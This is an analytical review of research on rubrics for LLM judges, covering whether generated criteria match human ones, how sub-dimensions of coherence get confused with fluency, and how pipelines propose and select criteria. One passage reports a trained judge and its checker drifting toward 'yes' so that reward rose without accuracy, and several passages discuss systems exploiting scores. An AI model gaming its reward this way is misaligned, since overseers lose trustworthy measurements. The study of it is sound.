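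Scores fell for 81.0% to 97.8% of the damaged outputs, depending on the dataset, and stability was better than a random baseline. But this tests overall quality. Although Ryan and colleagues cite Campbell and Fiske's work on discriminant validity, they don't damage one quality and check that the scores for others stay the same. A "logical flow" criterion would pass if its scores fell in response to spelling mistakes. The harmless edits used to test stability include reordering. If that means moving sentences, a coherence criterion that ignored sentence order would do better on stability than one that depended on it.

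Only content validity concerns whether a metric's name matches what it measures, and the reader of the report has to check this. Ryan and colleagues therefore advise developers to have domain experts remove spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses. This should work for a metric obviously irrelevant to the task. But an expert who read only the description of "logical flow" would probably keep it, and would need a perturbation test to discover that its score changes with spelling.

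A misnamed criterion may do no harm if the developer cares only about the overall result. When Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics to optimise an airline assistant, its success rate on new tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Optimising directly for success gave 68%, though the 72% and 68% results are within each other's margins of error.

### Are generated rubrics worse than human ones?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, concludes that generated rubrics favour surface features such as format and length, and tend to miss requirements that a request only implies. As evidence, it cites a 27% gain in accuracy when human rubrics replaced generated ones on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers.

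That figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. For the human rubrics, two annotators independently wrote yes/no questions from the request alone, and a senior reviewer kept the questions on which they agreed. A request for a walking tour for elderly people, for example, implies rest breaks and accessible routes even if it mentions neither. Judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the preferred answer about 58% of the time, and human rubrics raised this by 27 percentage points. Extra computation kept helping judges with human rubrics, but its benefit shrank quickly with generated ones.

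Many of the pairs were chosen because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. GPT-4o-mini without a rubric was right only 40.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The 27 points are therefore an estimate of the gap when surface features mislead, and the gap could be much smaller on ordinary answers. Generated rubrics were still better than none on these pairs, but Chen, Han and colleagues describe a test on another benchmark, JudgeBench, in which simple generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

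A machine can close most of the gap if it learns from the right examples. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) selects criteria by whether they separate good answers from bad ones in difficult pairs. On RubricBench, the same judge got these results:

| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge | 59.0% |
| Learned from difficult pairs | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |

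GPT-5.4 using its own rubrics reached only 60.3%, so the examples mattered far more than a stronger model. This is probably because a criterion that rewards fluency doesn't help when the more fluent answer is the worse one. Human rubrics kept a clearer lead on safety, where rare distinctions matter, such as when a chatbot should refuse. The example-based approach selects criteria by how well they predict a verdict, so a useful criterion could still have the wrong name.

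Generated rubrics differ from human ones in length too. *Rubricon* (2026), which introduces a generator of the same name, gives the average number of criteria per rubric on four benchmarks:

| Rubrics from | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30.5 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| QSRG, an automatic method | 22.1 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Rubricon | 41.9 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 23.4 |

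The experts' rubrics were about four times as long on one benchmark as on another, while QSRG produced about 20 criteria on every benchmark. A longer list may cover more, but it can also give too little weight to the criteria that matter most. If all criteria count equally, a response that leaves the rest breaks out of the walking tour loses 20% of the score with five criteria and 5% with twenty. On RubricBench, most human rubrics have four to six questions. Five of the six automatic methods in *Rubricon* averaged between 17 and 21.

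Many of the generated rubrics also barely separated the two answers. Across the six methods, the scores differed by more than 0.10 in only 46% to 62% of the comparisons, and *Rubricon* leaves the other comparisons out of its accuracy figures.

Human-written rubrics don't always perform best. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) builds rubrics for research questions by collecting points from several reports and merging them. These rubrics won 70% of their matches, compared with 40% for rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge and 28% for human-written ones. This is one paper's test of its own method on one set of questions, but like the result for learned rubrics, it suggests that a model writes better criteria when it is given relevant material than when it has only the request.

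### Codified and subjective subjects

Another way to improve a generated rubric is to have the model first recall what it knows about the subject. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) do this with a method called MERG in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. The judge writes down relevant knowledge, lists biases that might affect its judgment, writes a rubric for the task, and then scores the text, citing specific passages as evidence. Song, Zheng and Xu tested MERG on 100 WritingBench requests, with Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges.

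One request was for an investment pitch by a Chinese education company. The answer projected rapid growth in private tutoring for schoolchildren, a business China had banned in 2021. Under WritingBench's criteria, Gemini gave it 9.9 and Claude 9.3, with praise for its formatting and tone. With MERG, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

MERG generally made the judges agree less. The average correlation between their scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for answers by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for answers by a large Qwen model. The effect depended on the subject:

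| Domain | Change in correlation between judges |
|---|---|
| Academic writing | +0.27 |
| Education | +0.22 |
| Literature | −0.06 |

Song and colleagues attribute the split to differences in the subjects' standards. Academic and educational writing follow established professional rules, so judges that recall those rules have a common standard to apply. Literature is more subjective, so their judgments can legitimately differ.

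The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Higher agreement between judges doesn't mean higher accuracy, as the investment pitch shows, and these figures include no comparison with people. Agreement also fell much less in literature than it did overall. If all the figures come from comparable answers, it must have fallen more in other domains, such as finance or politics and law, which have professional standards too.

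Some of the disagreement may have a simpler cause. All three judges used the same criteria in the ordinary condition, but each wrote its own with MERG. When Song and colleagues gave the judges the same five dimension names and let them write the rest, the shared names alone restored 62% of the total agreement. Judges may agree partly because they share labels, even if they define "structure" or "style" differently.

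Task-specific criteria can also omit the dimension a developer wanted to measure. For a Gothic horror story, MERG produced "Atmospheric Dread Construction" and "The Uncanny Familiar" in place of general criteria such as "Style" and "Coherence". These may better indicate whether the story works, but they leave the developer without a coherence score to compare with those of other texts.

### The case for automation

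Rubrics written by experts are expensive. Chen, Han and colleagues note that 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench, and that another benchmark, ExpertLongBench, took more than ten hours of expert time per task. At that rate, the 1,239 requests in WritingBench would take one expert over 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. A model can write criteria for all of them at a small fraction of the cost.

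A mathematical argument also supports changing the criteria with the task. The survey describes a 2025 proof by Gupta and colleagues that, for any fixed and finite set of criteria, some possible definition of quality is uncorrelated with its scores. For example, a rubric that covers only fluency and length gives no information about accuracy if accuracy varies independently of both.

Chen, Han and colleagues conclude that criteria must vary with the task. But a generated rubric is also a finite set, so it avoids the problem only if the model picks criteria that fit the task. Results on RubricBench suggest that models often don't. For a narrow job, such as scoring the coherence of news summaries, a fixed definition may be adequate.

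People can also choose poor criteria. The survey cites a study that compared rubric dimensions with a business's conversion rate, the share of contacts that lead to a sale or a similar result. Some dimensions barely correlated with that rate, and including them in the total score diluted the effect of the useful ones. A regression like the one in AutoMetrics would give such dimensions little weight, given enough ratings.

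Some of the saved work comes back when the model changes. According to research that Chen, Han and colleagues cite, a model applies its own rubrics fairly consistently, but different models apply them differently. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics generated with one model worked less well when another model applied them. They recommend rerunning AutoMetrics when a better model comes out, which would give the experts a new list of metrics to check.

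## Why let people choose the sub-dimensions?

Some pipelines let a model score a text's coherence but leave people to decide which sub-dimensions make it up. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A person can say which narrow qualities belong to coherence.
2. Narrow qualities are easier to check than coherence as a whole.
3. A judge limited to those qualities has less room to reward fluency instead.

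If all three are true, the score should track coherence more closely when developers use it to select or train systems. The evidence only partly supports each of them.

### Dividing coherence into three

Suppose a developer divides coherence into three sub-dimensions:

- Sentence order: events and ideas come in an order that a reader can follow.
- Correct connectives: words such as "however" and "therefore" fit the relation between the sentences they join.
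- Clear reference: phrases such as "she" or "during that time" point to something the reader can identify.

A model then proposes a fourth sub-dimension of coherence, "smooth, natural phrasing". SummEval defines fluency as a quality of individual sentences, so a reviewer can take one sentence out of the text and see whether the fault is still there. "In March happened the closing of the old bridge by the council" is still clumsy on its own. "Repairs took eleven weeks" is fine by itself, so any fault must come from where it appears in the text. The reviewer rejects the proposal because clumsy phrasing is a fault in single sentences, which makes it a matter of fluency, not coherence.

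The test leaves some borderline cases. For example, a wrong "although" can break the logic within one sentence, and the reviewer has to decide whether the connectives criterion covers that.

Here are the scores that a careful judge might give to four versions of the bridge story:

| Version | Order | Connectives | Reference | Phrasing | Average without phrasing | Average with phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
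| Original | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Clumsy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Shuffled and clumsy | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

A developer whose system writes the shuffled and clumsy version might add a step that only polishes sentences. If phrasing is one of the sub-dimensions, the "coherence" score rises from 2.0 to 3.0, although the order is as bad as before. If phrasing is left out, the score stays at 2.3, and the developer has a reason to work on the order.

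### Can people say what belongs?

SummEval's definitions settle the bridge example, but experts often find it harder to draw such boundaries. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) studied criteria that procurement experts had written for sentences in commercial documents. The experts wanted to sort sentences by the kind of benefit they offered a buyer: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety, with a fourth category for sentences that offered none. They divided each kind of benefit into three yes/no questions, which they refined in workshops and a pilot.

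Five language models then answered all nine questions for 4,699 sentences. Of the sentences that triggered any category, 44.6% triggered at least two. A sentence about software that automates data processing could be read as promising efficiency, a better working life or fewer compliance errors. Five experts who had helped agree on the categories also sorted 389 of the sentences. Their agreement was only about 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

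Part of the disagreement came from having to choose a single category. A coherence rubric doesn't require that, because the same text can get separate scores for order and reference. The reviewer in the bridge example also has an easier job, since they only have to reject proposals that clearly belong elsewhere. People can probably do this when the definitions are good. In Hu and colleagues' annotation study, people with detailed definitions mostly agreed that spelling mistakes didn't reduce coherence. But people also wrote the published definition of coherence that requires sentences to "sound natural", so letting people choose the sub-dimensions doesn't guarantee that fluency will be kept out.

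### Are narrow qualities easier to check?

*DramaChain Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the quality of AI-generated short dramas into dozens of narrow dimensions, covering everything from storyboards to finished videos. Three people and an LLM-based judge scored each of 5,569 items. The human baseline is the correlation between one annotator's scores and the average of the other two. The judge's figure is its correlation with the average of all three, which favours the judge slightly because an average of three people contains less noise than an average of two.

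| Dimension | Human baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Storyboard: dialogue matches the script | 0.442 | 0.728 |
| Storyboard: covers the script's events | 0.150 | 0.497 |
| Storyboard: narrative flow | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| Storyboard: restraint in additions | −0.023 | 0.110 |
| Video: sound matches picture | 0.448 | 0.075 |

The judge did best on dialogue, where the script contains the right answer word for word. It did much worse on narrative flow, which includes the order of shots and is the closest thing here to coherence. It could hardly match sound to picture, even though that task is narrow and objective and people agreed on it fairly well.

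Shi and colleagues found that two things predicted the judge's performance better than how subjective a dimension was: whether its criterion could be turned into a list of checks, and whether it required fine perception. By those standards, clear reference is a good sub-dimension for a machine to score. Sentence order is less suitable because the judge still has to compare sentences across the whole text.

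Countable criteria can also produce agreement without accuracy. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric for emotional-support conversations so that judges had more to count. The spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%, and they gave identical scores in 19 of 20 cases, while a small Qwen judge hardly changed. In the bridge example, judges who counted connectives would agree perfectly, but the count wouldn't show whether the connectives were right.

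### Does a short list leave less room for fluency?

The scores in the bridge table depend on the judge applying each criterion correctly. Suppose instead that the judge takes a point off the scores for order, connectives and reference whenever the wording is clumsy. The clumsy version then gets three 4s and an average of 4.0, the same average it got before the reviewer removed phrasing from the list, so clumsy wording still lowers its score.

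People chose CheckEval's sub-dimensions, so it is a partial test of whether human choice stops a judge from confusing the qualities it scores. In Li and Chaturvedi's comparison, CheckEval reduced the dependence between dimensions on SummEval but increased it on Topical-Chat. Letting people choose the sub-dimensions therefore doesn't reliably prevent the confusion.

Scores can also drift while the criteria stay fixed. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge without giving it the correct answers. The judge explained its reasoning and gave a yes/no verdict on each criterion. A copy of the model then checked the reasoning against a second rubric, and the copy's score became the judge's reward. At first the copy answered yes/no questions too. Training made "yes" more likely in both roles, so the reward rose without the judge becoming more accurate.

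Liu and colleagues fixed this by having the copy give a score from 0 to 4. With that change, a small Qwen judge gained 12.9 percentage points on a set of human-verified verdicts. The copy's scores still became less reliable late in training, so the researchers used 100 prompts with human-checked answers to decide when to stop. A developer who relies on human-selected sub-dimensions needs a similar check on how the judge applies them.

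Requiring the judge to name each fault could make some substitutions easier to spot. DramaChain Bench requires any score below 5 to have at least one label from a fixed list for that dimension, which the judge and the annotators share. For sentence order, such a list might include "effect comes before its cause" and "unexplained jump in time". A judge that lowered the order score because of clumsy wording would have to name a fault that wasn't in the text or choose "other". Reviewers could count how often that happened.

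### Selection by numerical rules

People don't have to select the sub-dimensions, even when they wrote the candidates. Huang and colleagues started with nine hand-written dimensions for chatbots that give emotional support. One was advice restraint, or knowing when not to give advice. Scoring it separately was useful because its score fell by 2.44 points on a 10-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32.

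Fixed rules then reduced the nine dimensions to seven by dropping the two most redundant. The aim was to find the smallest set that ranked the chatbots almost the same way as the full set. The remaining seven kept their original wording, and Huang and colleagues used them for their main comparison of 49 models.

In a later stage, a language model proposed changes to the list, such as adding or dropping a dimension. The software kept the best proposal only if it raised the list's fitness:

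fitness = discrimination × reliability × transfer × orthogonality

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Discrimination is how well the list separates the chatbots, reliability is how stable the scores are from run to run, transfer is how well the list works on new kinds of conversation, and orthogonality is how little its dimensions overlap. Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal can't score well by improving one factor and ruining another. The list grew from seven dimensions to eleven, and the process stopped after four rounds without improvement.

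This rule would probably accept "smooth, natural phrasing" as part of coherence. Better systems tend to write smoother sentences, so the criterion separates them. Its scores are likely to be stable and to work on new texts, and it overlaps little with sentence order. With invented numbers, the fitness of the list might change like this:

| List | Discrimination | Reliability | Transfer | Orthogonality | Fitness |
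|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, connectives, reference | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| The same, with phrasing | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

None of the four factors depends on whether a criterion is part of coherence. Orthogonality even favours criteria that aren't part of it, because they add information that the others lack.

### Admission tests

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, have a stricter rule for a different purpose, which is measuring whether language models obey a written policy. A dimension has to pass five tests:

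| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Construct | It names a distinct failure that a regulator would recognise |
| Independence | Its correlation with every other admitted dimension is below 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | It moves by more than 0.02 when someone deliberately changes the relevant behaviour |
| Discrimination | It separates two models by more than chance would explain |
| Attribution | It moves by less than 0.05 when other judges replace the original one |

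The independence test excluded one of Rhodes and Singer's measures because it correlated with their main compliance score at between 0.71 and 0.84. Their two measured dimensions passed the attribution test only for their ranking of the models. A single model's compliance score could differ by as much as 0.22 among three judges.

The attribution test would be useful for coherence too, since a score that changes with the judge partly measures the judge. But the independence test could remove the wrong criterion. Shuffling sentences damages both order and reference, so those two scores may be highly correlated, while the phrasing score's correlation with either might stay below 0.60, so someone still has to decide what the list should measure.

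Shi and colleagues select dimensions by human agreement instead. They defined 66 and retired three because annotators' scores for them were close to random, which left 63. This is a sensible minimum requirement, because testing a judge against random scores is pointless, but they didn't apply it strictly. They kept the dimension "restraint in additions", which has a human baseline of −0.023, and recommend repairing its criterion.

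Selecting sub-dimensions by how well raters agree has its own bias toward qualities that are easy to see, because people agree on those most easily. SummEval's experts agreed poorly before they discussed their ratings, so a strict agreement rule applied at that point might have discarded coherence and kept a count of spelling mistakes.

### Who proposes, who selects and who scores

People can also stay involved after a model proposes criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Attune, which compares records such as CVs or patient notes in pairs, turns the comparisons into scores, and derives criteria and rules from them. The user can then edit the criteria and rules, correct individual scores or change how the scores are distributed. In a study with eight domain experts, participants quickly came to trust the criteria. Their trust may have been justified,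 but a reviewer who approves a list quickly is less likely to notice a criterion that has a plausible name but measures fluency.

Wang and Sharma (2026) divide the work differently in *AI-Assisted Economic Measurement from Survey Instruments*. They analyse a survey about pensions, so their dimensions describe people's answers rather than the quality of a text. The researchers choose broad dimensions, such as beliefs and constraints. A model then proposes sub-dimensions within them, each with a definition and rules about what it includes and excludes. The model sees only the survey questions, so it can't select sub-dimensions by how well they predict the answers. Statistical tests then check whether each sub-dimension improves predictions on new data and whether it overlaps with the others.

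| Pipeline | Proposes | Selects | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | People | People | Model |
| AutoMetrics | Model, plus a bank of published metrics | Regression, with experts advised to prune the result | Models and published metrics |
| Huang and colleagues, early stage | People | Fixed rules | Models |
| Huang and colleagues, later stage | Model | Fixed rules | Models |
| Shi and colleagues | People | Agreement between annotators | Model with measuring tools |
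| Rhodes and Singer | People | Admission test | Model |
| Chopra and colleagues | Model | Model, then the user edits | Model |
| Wang and Sharma | People for dimensions, model for sub-dimensions | Statistical tests | Formula applied to survey answers |

The designers give various reasons for limiting what the machine may decide. Lee and colleagues had seen models conflate coherence with fluency. Shi and colleagues want dimensions that people can score reproducibly, and Rhodes and Singer want scores that depend on the model under test, not on the judge. Wang and Sharma want to keep the list of sub-dimensions from drifting into distinctions that economists can't interpret, but that is a change in the list itself, not Goodhart-style drift. Huang and colleagues call their fitness rule "anti-gaming" because it guards against proposals that raise one factor at the expense of another. It does not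 guard against systems that learn to exploit the finished score.

The argument that letting people choose the sub-dimensions limits Goodhart-style drift is an inference from the training experiments, in which models improved most on the criteria that were easiest to satisfy. If "smooth phrasing" counts towards coherence, a model will probably learn to raise its coherence score by phrasing things more smoothly.

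### When people change their minds

A list of sub-dimensions that people fix in advance may be wrong, because people often learn what they care about by reading outputs. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in their 2024 work on EvalGen, a system that proposes criteria based on people's analysis of a model's outputs. Chopra and colleagues saw the same thing when they watched 12 people experienced with LLM judges as they scored CVs, essays, patient records or product listings. The participants found their criteria gradually, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

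This is a good reason to let the list change, but people can still choose what goes on it. Suppose a developer reads 50 summaries, notices that many state the same fact twice, and adds "no needless repetition" to the rubric. Scores will fall even if the system hasn't changed. The developer can avoid confusion by numbering each version of the rubric and rescoring old outputs whenever it changes. The new criterion also needs the same review as one proposed by a machine, since repeating a fact might belong under coherence, relevance or neither.

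If people revise their criteria while reading outputs that training has already polished, they might come to treat polish as part of coherence. A set of older or deliberately damaged texts would give them something to compare those outputs with.

### When a split moves the problem

Revising a criterion doesn't always make it clearer. The criterion that Rair and colleagues found most problematic was a question about reputation and recognition, which often split the models' votes and also overlapped with a question about perceived quality. It covered both verifiable facts, such as certificates and awards, and vaguer claims of prestige. The experts gave the facts their own question and merged the vaguer claims with the one about perceived quality. Five models answered the old and new questions. A near tie is a 3–2 vote in either direction, and the percentages cover only sentences that got at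 least one "yes":

| Question | Sentences with a "yes" | Near ties | Unanimous "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: reputation and recognition | 826 | 34.0% | 13.7% |
| Old: perceived quality | 1,130 | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| New: certificates, awards and similar recognition | 84 | 28.6% | 16.7% |
| New: positive perception | 1,130 | 32.0% | 34.1% |

The question about certificates was somewhat more stable than the old reputation question, but it rarely applied. The merged question was much less stable than the old one about quality. Near ties rose from about 28% for the two old questions combined to 32% for the two new ones. Rair and colleagues conclude that changing a criterion "shifts and relocates" instability rather than removing it.

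That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The evidence comes from one revision that merged criteria as well as splitting one, and the votes came from models, not people. Some of the figures are also odd. Only 17% of the sentences that triggered the certificates question had triggered the old reputation question, which was supposed to include it. The positive-perception question has exactly the same sentence count as the old quality question, but only 23% of its sentences had triggered the old one, so there may be a copying error.

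Still, the result is a warning for anyone who divides coherence into sub-dimensions. Moving unclear cases from "reference" to "connectives" would make the reference score look more reliable and the connectives score less reliable. After a split, a developer should retest the neighbouring criteria as well as the new ones.

### Missing qualities and expert time

Order, connectives and reference don't cover all of coherence. A summary could score well on all three and still wander between topics or never reach its point. If developers train a system on the average of the three scores, the training doesn't reward improvement in anything else. It would be more honest to call that average a score for the three sub-dimensions than a score for coherence. Having people occasionally rate the whole text could show whether the list has missed something important.

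Adding criteria helps less than it may seem to. Huang and colleagues tested 31 further dimensions alongside their original nine, but on new data none separated the chatbots better than the seven they had kept. The gains had looked about eight times as large on the data used to choose the dimensions.

How much time human selection takes depends on how often the list changes. A reviewer can check four proposed sub-dimensions for news summaries in a few minutes and use the result for thousands of texts. WritingBench has new criteria for every request, so a reviewer would have 6,195 to check. At one minute each, that would take over 100 hours.

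Checking whether people can score the sub-dimensions reproducibly takes more time. In DramaChain Bench, the median annotation took 23 minutes. At that rate, three annotations for each of the 5,569 items would take roughly 6,400 hours. A developer with a few text dimensions would need far fewer hours.

### Human and machine selection under the same judge

The existing comparisons don't test whether people select sub-dimensions better than machines do. RubricBench compares human rubrics with generated ones, but people wrote the human questions as well as selecting them. Huang and colleagues compared six selection methods by how many effectively independent dimensions remained, which doesn't show whether each dimension belonged. A fair experiment would start with one pool of proposed sub-dimensions, let people select from it in one condition and a machine in the other, and give both lists to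 the same judge.

Rhodes and Singer did check a machine's selections against a person's, though the selections were policy rules rather than qualities of a text. A panel of three models read 1,003 rules and, by majority vote, kept the 489 it judged an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response. A domain expert then judged 30 kept and 30 rejected rules without knowing the panel's decisions. Among the kept rules, the expert agreed with 94.4% of those from AI companies' specifications for their own models, but only 50.0% of those from analytical guidance, such as reports on banking. A figure of 94.4% requires at least 18 rules (17 of 18), which leaves at most 12 of the 30 kept rules for guidance. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a machine's selections need checking again whenever the material changes.
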